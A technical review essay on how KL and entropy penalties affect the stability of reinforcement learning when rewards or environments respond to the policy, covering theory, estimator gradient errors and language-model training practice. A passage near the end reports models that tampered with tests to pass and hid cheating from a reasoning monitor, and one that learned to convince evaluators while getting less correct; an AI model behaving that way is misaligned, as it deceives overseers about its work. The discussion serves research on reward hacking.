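Their bound on the lost reward has a similar problem. They prove that the stable policy comes within a constant times S^(3/2)·(ε_r + S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶ of the best return in its own environment. In the example, where the return is at most 10, this expression is about 316,000 without the unstated constant. The direct argument gives a much tighter bound. The sum of squared entries is at most 100, so with λ just above 0.01, the penalty lowers the return by at most about 0.5.

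The bounds improve as the environment becomes less responsive. Mandal and colleagues also compare the stable policy with the policy that performs best once the environment's response is taken into account. The main term in their bound on the performance loss is proportional to the environment's sensitivity raised to the power 2/3, so making the environment a thousand times less responsive would cut this term by a factor of a hundred.

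### Grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid-world, a small simulated map where an actor tries to reach a goal. The learner chooses the actor's direction at each step, but other agents, the followers, can override it by majority vote. Each follower that intervenes loses 0.05. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, most cells subtract 0.01 or 0.02, and hazardous cells subtract 0.5. Each follower plans with a slightly wrong map, so some interventions are unnecessary or harmful.

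The followers respond to the learner's latest policy by choosing actions through a softmax of their estimated values. A sharpness parameter sets how strongly small differences in value affect their choices. At λ = 1, retraining converged with a sharpness of 5 but not with 200, where the followers nearly always choose the action with the highest estimated value. With a sharpness of 10, retraining converged only for large enough λ, and converged faster as λ increased.

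So retraining can fail in practice, and more regularization can fix it, but the penalty didn't have to be nearly as strong as the theorem requires. Even with 10 states and fixed transitions, the theorem would permit λ = 1 only if the reward sensitivity were below about 1/7,000,000. The experiment covers one small environment and doesn't report the sensitivities, so we can't tell from it how high the true threshold was.

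The learner can also take one gradient step per round instead of finding the exact optimum, which converged with small step sizes and diverged with large ones. When the learner had only sampled trajectories from the new environment, retraining reached a neighbourhood of the stable policy, which shrank with more samples.

### Later thresholds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theory to environments with very many states, in which the rewards and transitions depend linearly on a limited set of features. Its threshold on λ is also much lower, with a reported improvement by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³ for an ordinary table of states.

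If each state and action has its own feature, the threshold for the 10-state example falls from 76,000 to 0.031, about three times the value from the direct argument. At that threshold, the stable policy is guaranteed to lose at most 1.6 of a return of up to 10. Most of the apparent loss from requiring stability in this example was therefore an artefact of the earlier proof.

However, the newer theorem requires the transitions to respond weakly to the policy, and no choice of λ can ensure that. With four actions per state in the same example, the transitions' sensitivity has to stay below about 0.0036. As in the mean-field games of Akbaş and colleagues, regularizing the policy can't compensate for an environment that reacts too strongly.

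*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that adjusts slowly, so that it depends on its previous state as well as on the new policy. Users who learn how a chatbot behaves over several weeks would fit this description. The paper's threshold on λ is proportional to 1/(1 − h), where h measures the dependence on the previous environment, so increasing h from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the threshold fivefold.

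Retraining less often can lower the threshold. If the learner keeps each policy for several rounds, the environment has time to settle, and the threshold shrinks in proportion to how weakly the environment depends on the current policy. Rank and colleagues also propose training on samples from several of these rounds together, which converged significantly faster in their simulations than retraining every round or using only the latest samples. Less frequent retraining can thus replace some regularization, but it makes updates slower.

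### Stable policies that earn little

Another possible drawback of convergence is that the stable policy may not be a good one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses A with probability p, then A earns ½ − k·p and B earns ½ + k·p, for some k below ¼. Always choosing B is stable and earns ½. Choosing A a quarter of the time earns ½ + k/8 on average, because choosing A raises the reward for B. Retraining without a penalty moves away from this better policy, because B always earns at least as much as A.

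A KL penalty can help here. With k = 0.2 and a 50/50 reference, β = 0.091 makes retraining settle at 25% A, which is the best policy. A much larger β would keep the policy near 50% A, where its reward is only about ½. If β is below about 0.07, retraining doesn't settle. At β = 0.02, the policy ends up alternating between almost 0% and almost 50% A, and either policy gets a reward of about ½ once the environment has responded. Regularization therefore lowers reward in the current environment but may raise it once the environment responds.

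The opposite happens when an answer earns more the more often the policy gives it. Suppose each answer's reward equals the share of the time the policy gives it, for instance because people come to like what they know. Always giving the same answer, whether A or B, earns 1, while a 50/50 policy earns only ½. With an entropy bonus of α = 0.7, retraining still converges to the 50/50 policy from every start. Both answers then have the same reward, so further rounds of retraining don't change the policy.

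This policy is poor even by the standard of the regularized objective. Accounting for the environment's response, the best policy with the same entropy bonus gives one answer about 91% of the time and earns a reward of 0.84. With α = 0.2, the 50/50 policy is no longer an attractor, and retraining from any other start leads to a policy that gives one answer about 99% of the time and earns 0.99. The bonus that guarantees a unique stable point therefore also removes stable points with higher reward.

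Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a stable policy can fall short of the best one by a fixed amount. They note that the earlier extensions, including those for contaminated data and several competing agents, were all designed to find stable policies.

Their own algorithm aims for the best policy instead. It deploys slightly altered versions of the current policy, measures each one's reward after the environment has responded, and uses the differences to estimate which way to move. In a simulation with an entropy bonus of 0.5, it did better than retraining, whether or not the bonus was counted. The guarantee requires the bonus to be strong compared with the environment's response, and the number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the required accuracy, so halving the error takes about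 16 times as many. For a language model, where each evaluation could mean deploying a model and collecting human labels, this seems unaffordable at present.

### The same trade-off in large populations

Entropy-regularized mean-field games involve the same trade-off, between an equilibrium players can reach and one that leaves nobody with a better option. Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between roads A and B. Road A is better by 0.5 if traffic splits evenly, but each road gets worse as more people use it. If a share p of drivers takes road A, road A's advantage is 0.5 − (2p − 1), so the roads are equally good when 75% of drivers take A.

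Drivers who always pick the road that was better yesterday never reach this point, because they all take A one day and B the next. This is a simple case of the abrupt responses that Cui and Koeppl found in games without smoothing.

With an entropy bonus of α = 0.5, the smallest value for which the general bound guarantees convergence here, repeated responses settle at 62% on road A. Road A is still better by 0.25 at that point, so a driver who always took it would gain about 0.095 per trip. Game theorists call this gain exploitability. It is the same kind of loss as in the two-answer case, where the maximum was 0.28α, or 0.14 for α = 0.5.

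As in the two-answer loop, adding a penalty for departing from the previous policy allows a smaller α, which reduces this loss. If α is 0.05 and the drivers have a KL penalty with coefficient 0.25 for departing from yesterday's policy, traffic settles at about 73% on road A and the possible gain falls to 0.013.

This is consistent with the minimum loss of 1/(8L), which applies to a rule that depends only on the current rewards. In the long run, the drivers' policy is very sensitive to a lasting change in the roads. The combination also works only because congestion pushes traffic back toward balance.

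### Strong optimization or a moderate penalty

A pessimistic reading of these results is that a developer can get a useful bound only by giving up the optimization that justified the training. Reinforcement learning is most valuable when it finds outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, which is also when the sensitivity constant has to be large.

On a more optimistic reading, a moderate β makes the policy much more stable while giving up little reward. If the reference already gives good answers 10% of the time and their reward is 1 higher than that of the other answers, the policy gives them 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. At that β, the span constant is 2.5, so a refit that changes rewards by a span of 0.01 can move the policy by at most 0.025. The small loss in the two-answer case and the much lower threshold of Mandal and Radanović both support this reading.

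Which reading applies depends on the rarity of the good outputs and the strength of the feedback. Suppose that one β has to be high enough to stabilize the two-answer loop on one prompt, and low enough for a rare output with lead g to reach half the probability on another. Both conditions can hold only if

c < 2g/ln((1 − p)/p).

For a lead of 1, c must therefore be below 0.91 if the good output has a probability of 10%, below 0.14 at one in a million and below 0.029 at 10^−30. Moderate penalties thus look adequate for making a model's better behaviors more consistent, but not for finding long solutions that it would almost never write, unless refits change the rewards very little.

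Even under strong optimization, a policy that already concentrates on a clearly better output barely responds to small reward changes. With β = 0.01 and a reward lead of 1, an output that started at a probability of 10^−30 has practically all the probability, and still does if its lead falls to 0.9. The jump occurs near a lead of 0.69, where a fall of 0.04 takes the output from 88% to 12%. Strong optimization can therefore be stable for many rounds, but only while the lead stays well above that value, and the next refit can shrink it.

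The lost reward also need not mean lost quality. A penalty that keeps a policy from finding an excellent solution with a probability of 10^−30 also keeps it from finding an equally rare answer that exploits an error in the reward model. When the reward is learned, the loss therefore overstates what people would give up, because some of that reward would have come from exploiting such errors.

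## What penalties do in trained language models

Developers of language models mostly use KL coefficients too small to limit the policy's response to a reward change of 1, and many have dropped the penalty. Training also departs from the theory because runs stop early and some common code applies a penalty other than the intended one.

### Coefficients in practice

A reward change of 1 is large. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, it is the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, adding 1 to the reward of one of two equally scored responses raises its predicted win rate from 50% to 73%.

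OpenAI compared KL coefficients (β) for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, by having people rate the outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor results at 0 and 2, and the best results around 0.01 to 0.02. At the poorly rated β = 2, if rewards change by 1, the tanh bound limits the policy's shift to a total variation distance of 0.12. At 0.02 and below, the limit is practically 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the policy.

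*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed coefficient of 0.05, or 0.0325 with reward models of 70 billion parameters, which benefited from a weaker penalty while smaller ones did not. PPO's results were robust to large differences in the range of the reward models' scores. That would be surprising at the exact optimum, where doubling the range has the same effect as halving β. *VinePPO* (2024) tried four coefficients between 0.1 and 0.0001 and used the smallest, so an even weaker penalty might have worked better.

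Reasoning models were trained with weaker penalties, applied in a different place. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, put the penalty directly in the training loss. *DeepSeek-R1* did the same, with a coefficient of 0.001. Xu's experiments also used this coefficient, as did *Euston* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to resist mathematical sycophancy. *Euston* describes the coefficient as low enough to give the policy substantial freedom, so it treats a separate test of general capabilities as essential.

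Other developers have removed the penalty. As Lian writes it, the objective of DAPO, a successor to GRPO, has no KL term. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) set the coefficient to zero in three GRPO runs. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

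The table gives the linear bound for a reward change of 1 and the smallest reward change that could shift a policy by 0.1. A linear bound above 1 is uninformative.

| Work | Reward and penalty | β | Linear bound for a change of 1 | Change that allows a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Learned reward; penalty per token in the reward | 0.01–0.02 (best range) | 12.5–25 | 0.004–0.008 |
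| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Learned reward; penalty per token in the reward | 0.05 | 5 | 0.02 |
| The same, with 70-billion-parameter reward models | As above | 0.0325 | 7.7 | 0.013 |
| *VinePPO* | Reward at the last token; fixed coefficient | 0.0001 | 2,500 | 0.00004 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rule-based reward; penalty per token in the loss | 0.001 | 250 | 0.0004 |
| Xu | Learned rewards; penalty in the loss | 0.001 | 250 | 0.0004 |
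| *Euston* | Reward of 0 or 1; penalty in the loss | 0.001 | 250 | 0.0004 |
| DAPO | Rule-based reward; no penalty | None | No bound | Any change |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* | GRPO; penalty switched off | 0 | No bound | Any change |

In every row, the bound is vacuous for a reward change of 1. The figures also assume that the penalty is applied correctly and that rewards keep their original scale. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which breaks the second assumption, so in runs that do this, the bound is not guaranteed to hold even for the small changes in the last column.

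Per-token penalties add up over the whole answer. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that this lowers the reward for longer responses and could keep a model from learning to reason at length. If a policy diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats at each token and β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.75 for a 300-token answer but 41 for a 16,384-token answer, far more than the reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, the penalty for the long answer is 0.82. Developers who want long chains of reasoning therefore have a reason to choose a very small β, even though the sensitivity bound for whole answers doesn't depend on length. In *DeepSeekMath*'s objective, GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by the answer's length, which leaves their relative weight unchanged.

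Lambert gives two further reasons for the change. The first is that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. The second is that when models use tools over many turns, instability comes mainly from a mismatch between the policy that generates the answers and the one being trained, rather than from distance from the original model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instabilities grew beyond ten turns and were absent below five. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it.

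Limits on how far the policy can move from the sampling policy now serve part of the penalty's purpose. Yao and colleagues tested such limits and found that standard penalties on KL divergence or total variation can do worse than the penalty they propose. They attribute this to the gradients, which still depend on probability ratios. Like other trust regions, these limits don't bound the response to a reward change.

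### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Training code can't calculate the KL divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from sampled ones. For an answer with probability π under the policy and q under the reference, two common estimators are

k1 = ln(π/q) and k3 = q/π − 1 + ln(π/q).

Averaged over answers from the policy, both equal KL(π‖q). The second is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

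A KL estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer occurs. Code that puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it captures only the first effect, and code that subtracts it from the reward captures only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the loss version of this mistake in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

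With k1, the first effect averages to zero. In the two-answer example, if the policy answers A with probability p, raising the log-odds of A changes ln π at a rate of 1 − p for A and −p for B. Weighted by each answer's probability, these rates become p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p), which cancel. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, whatever β is, while putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient.

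With k3, the first effect is the gradient of KL(q‖π), the divergence with its arguments reversed. The second effect is the rest of the full gradient, so putting k3 in the reward penalizes KL(π‖q) − KL(q‖π). The policy then gets a bonus for the reversed divergence, which grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer that the reference gives approaches zero, so the objective has no optimum. With a 50/50 reference, a policy that answers A 10% of the time gets a net bonus of 0.14β, and one that answers A 0.1% of the time gets 2.1β.

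Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | What the gradient penalizes (for a single choice) | Exact optimum | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖q), as intended | Gibbs policy | Stable |
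| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Pure maximizer | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖q) − KL(q‖π) | None | Collapsed partly or fully at every β |
| k3 in the loss | KL(q‖π) | A different smooth policy | Stable |

Shah and colleagues suggest that the collapses come from high bias and variance in the gradient. The missing optimum is probably part of the bias, although the gradient is more complicated for answers of many tokens than for a single choice.

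Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its relative gains over k3 in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. In both combinations, smaller coefficients gave higher scores. A penalty of β = 1 would limit the response to 0.24 for a reward change of 1, but it scored worse than β = 0.05, where the bound places no meaningful limit on the response.

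### The reversed penalty and rare outputs

GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, so its stable training might suggest that the order of the divergence hardly matters. For common outputs, that is true. Tang and Munos give the optimum as

π(a) = β·q(a)/(λ − r(a)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a 50/50 reference and a gap equal to β, this policy answers A 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the Gibbs policy. Near a tie, both have the same sensitivity constant, 1/(4β).

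Rare outputs behave very differently, as a short calculation from the formula shows.

1. Multiply both sides by λ − r(a) and add over all answers. The result is that λ minus the policy's average reward equals β.
2. Every probability has to be positive, so λ exceeds the reward of every answer that the reference can give.
3. The average reward is therefore within β of the best available reward, however rare the best answer is under the reference.

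Suppose one answer has a reference probability of 10^−30 and a reward 1 higher than every other answer's. At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty gives it more than 90% of the probability, while the Gibbs policy gives it 2 × 10^−26.

Under the reversed penalty, a small change in reward can also move nearly all of one rare answer's probability to another. Suppose two answers each have a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty gives each of the two 45%. If the reward of one falls by 0.001, its share drops from 45% to 0.01%. The tanh bound would have limited the Gibbs policy's shift to 0.25 percentage points for the same change. So with k3 in the loss, the exact optimum can be far more sensitive to reward changes than one would expect from β, even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

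Training rarely gets close enough to this optimum for the difference to appear. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of divergence as a correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two divergences to be similar, and that longer training might make them differ more.

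Their second experiment started far from the reference. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it very little.

This experiment also exposed an error in losses that treat each token separately, which omit a token's effect on later tokens and their penalties. Including this effect reduced the divergence faster. The bound on whole answers assumes the complete gradient, so code that omits the effect doesn't quite optimize the objective behind the bound.

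Two simple corrections are to put k1 in the reward or to put half the square of k1 in the loss. The squared estimator is biased as a measure of KL divergence, but Tang and Munos show that its gradient is correct. For answers of many tokens, developers have to square the log-ratio of the whole answer. Neither correction is exact when a different version of the policy generated the answers.

### How far training gets

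Even with the right gradient, trained policies are far from the Gibbs optimum at the smallest coefficients. With a coefficient of β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000), or about 10^434. The Gibbs optimum would therefore solve almost every training problem that the reference policy solves with a probability above 10^−434, and no trained model comes close to this.

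In Mroueh's GRPO experiment, the odds of success implied by the average test scores grew by a factor of 2.3. If all questions were equally hard, a Gibbs policy would show the same growth with β = 1.2, but the experiment's nominal coefficient was 0.1. This estimate of the difference is crude because it mixes easy and hard questions and includes the effect of imperfect generalization to new questions. It agrees in direction with Song and Zhu, whose fitted coefficients were about three times those for exact optimization.

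Early stopping explains part of the shortfall, and it lowers sensitivity. In the two-answer example, let training follow the correct gradient from 50/50 with a small gap and learning rate η. After n steps, the policy has made a fraction

1 − exp(−ηβn/4)

of its full response to the gap. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this fraction is only 2.5% after 1,000 steps. The sensitivity constant at that point is about 6 instead of 250. The learning rates of large models aren't comparable to the one in this example, but the formula shows why lowering β further may change little in a short run. The penalty has hardly begun to act, and the number of steps determines the response.

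GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this protection, because the first steps no longer shrink with the reward gap.

Sampling noise also keeps policies away from the optimum. Tang and Munos trained a simple policy on 100 options with known rewards and a correct KL gradient. The policy approached the Gibbs optimum but stopped short of it, and it got closer when each step used more samples.

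With language models, there is the further problem that training never samples some outputs. *Euston* draws eight answers per prompt and uses no entropy bonus, so this sampling is the only source of exploration. If a run visited each prompt ten times and the policy didn't change, an answer with a probability of 1% would appear at least once in 55% of runs, and one with a probability of one in a million would appear in 0.008%. Raising the reward of the rarer answer would therefore usually have no effect on the trained policy, even though the exact optimum might switch to that answer completely.

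Unexplored outputs therefore lower the average response to a reward change, but they can increase the differences between runs. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would appear in about 8% of these runs. If it earned a much higher reward, those runs might learn to give it often while the others never discovered it, so two runs with the same reward function could end with very different policies.

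Ziegler and colleagues saw a milder form of this when KL divergences varied across seeds. Xu argues that noise from small batches constantly perturbs the policy and can stop it from settling when many answers are nearly tied. He suggests this explains drift and differences between runs, but doesn't test it with an experiment. Differences between seeds don't shrink as the reward change gets smaller, so the convergence theorem's bound can't hold for individual runs, though it might still hold for an average over many runs.

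A KL penalty does help in some noisy settings. Shah and colleagues trained models asynchronously, on answers from versions of the policy several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty. A coefficient of 0.005 stabilized it with the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss, although no estimator they tested has the correct gradient in this setting. With that coefficient, the sensitivity constant would be 50 under exact optimization, so a penalty can stabilize training without usefully bounding the policy's response to reward changes.

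Policies can also stay near the reference without any penalty. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward rose while the divergence increased and then fluctuated. He also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the original policy. A small measured divergence is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is controlling the policy.

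Strengthening the penalty doesn't always change the results in a consistent direction. Lian varied the penalty coefficient when training models on an arithmetic game and found no steady trend.

### Experiments that changed the reward

Xu reports the most direct test of how a large model responds to a changed reward. He trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on safety, human-values and general-task prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. Two runs used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model.

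The two trained models scored quite differently on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. A third model was trained with the first model's rewards, but without about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its scores also differed considerably from the first model's.

Xu presents this as strong evidence that small reward changes can cause large policy changes. But a slight edit to a reward model can change some rewards by a lot, and the paper reports neither the span nor the standard deviation of the difference. Its chart of benchmark scores shows that the policies differ, but we can't calculate a sensitivity constant without knowing the size of the reward change.

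The comparison also lacks repeated runs with different seeds. If two runs with identical rewards would have differed as much, the difference can't be attributed to the modification. The large effect of removing 200 prompts fits Xu's account, in which the data determine how the model balances its rewards, but it would also fit training that varies a lot from run to run.

The runs used GRPO-style group normalization and a KL coefficient of 0.001, with the k3 estimator in the loss. Theory provides no useful bound under these settings, so a large response wouldn't contradict the guarantee for the Gibbs policy. The experiment tests common practice and suggests that policies trained this way may be quite sensitive to reward changes.

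Xu also reinterprets several earlier experiments as examples of policy jumps. In one, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on programming tasks with a weak grader that only checked whether tests passed. Attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. A strong grader that penalized tampering produced a model that didn't cheat. When researchers instead penalized signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning, the model cheated less than before, but a monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained.

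These are large reward changes for the affected outputs. A grader that stops rewarding a cheating answer may lower its reward by 1, and at β = 0.1 that can shift as much as 0.99 of a smooth Gibbs policy's probability. The results show how much the choice of reward matters, but a smooth response could produce them as easily as a discontinuous one. Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in the reasoning experiment is unknown.

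The size of a coefficient in the reward can be a poor guide to the size of the reward change. Aggarwal and Welleck subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which an answer missed a requested length, and their models learned to control length well. An answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3, which is enough to lower its odds by a factor of exp(300) at a KL coefficient of 0.001.

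Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the sensitivity constant of a large language model.

A useful measurement would need several runs on each of two reward functions with a known difference. Suppose the share of answers with a bulleted list varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. With five runs on each reward, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.019, so the experiment could detect a shift of about 0.04. Researchers could also sample answers from the trained policy, compute the covariance between the presence of a list and the reward change, and divide it by β. If the policy were at the Gibbs optimum, the result would predict the shift for small reward changes. A much smaller measured shift would suggest that training had stopped early.

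Such an experiment would give a lower limit on the constant for the rewards tested. A different reward change, or a prompt with closer ties, might produce a larger response.

### Overoptimization with and without a penalty

Overoptimization experiments vary the strength of the penalty instead of the reward, so they measure the penalty's effects but not how strongly a policy responds to reward changes. The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against smaller reward models fitted to its labels. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their scores from the large model first rose and then fell.

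Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty let policies reach a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the true reward at that divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Consistent with this pattern, Tang and Munos later found that a stronger penalty let the model reach the same training reward at a lower divergence. Their reward checked answers against known solutions, so a higher score meant more correct answers on the training problems. Gao and colleagues saw a similar gain in the learned reward, but the extra reward didn't correspond to better answers.

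Stopping early is still valuable when the reward is flawed. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the best KL penalty prevented a large loss of true reward but produced only a small gain over the base policy. Stopping the unpenalized run at the right time might have worked about as well, but the developer would have needed a way to measure the true reward during training.

Human approval can be a misleading signal for deciding whether to continue training. Xu describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people. Its performance as perceived by human evaluators rose by 9.4 points, while its actual correctness fell by 1.8 points.

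Rule-based rewards avoid some of these problems. *Euston* gives a reward of 1 only if the model's final answer matches the label, so the policy can't raise its score by flattering a judge. But behavior the rule doesn't measure can still get worse. In a study by Fu and colleagues that Xu discusses, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average correctness from 14% to 28%, but the share of outputs that met every constraint in the instructions fell from 16% to 10%.

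A KL penalty can preserve such unrewarded abilities by keeping the policy near the original model. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues could predict the loss of earlier abilities from the KL divergence on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. This is a reason to control divergence even when nobody refits the reward. A hard limit or early stopping might work as well as a fixed coefficient for that purpose, although neither gives the same sensitivity bound.

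### Refitting in rounds

The experiments closest to the convergence theorem are those of Wolf and colleagues and of Ziegler and colleagues, who repeatedly refitted the reward model. Neither group measured the distance between successive reward models or showed that the policy had stopped changing.

Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001, which was too small for the exact bound to explain why their rounds appeared to settle. Short training may have limited the policy's response. Another possible explanation is that they pooled data from all rounds, so each new round made up a smaller share of the data and could change the reward model less.

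In the two-answer loop, this pooling alone can make the policy converge. If p̄ is the average probability of A over all rounds so far, the refitted gap is −c(2p̄ − 1), and each new policy changes p̄ less than the one before. With c = 1 and β = 0.25, the policy's probability of A starts at 52%, then moves to 46%, 52% and 50%, where it stays. When each refit used only the newest data, the same loop ended up alternating between 98% and 2%.

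With pooled data, this loop converges at any positive β, because the average keeps moving toward the balance point in ever smaller steps. A small β only makes the early rounds more erratic. For a pure maximizer, the reward gap also shrinks toward zero, but the policy keeps switching between "always A" and "always B". So the policy may not have settled even when the reward model has nearly stopped changing.

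Pooling old labels with new ones slows self-reinforcing feedback but does not stop it. If annotators come to prefer whichever answer they see more often, the gap is +c(2p̄ − 1), and the pooled loop still moves away from 50% when β is below c/2.

The choice of starting policy also affected Wolf and colleagues' results, and restarts from the original model were the most robust. In theory, the starting point shouldn't matter if training reaches the Gibbs optimum for a fixed reference, so this is further evidence that training stopped well short of that optimum.
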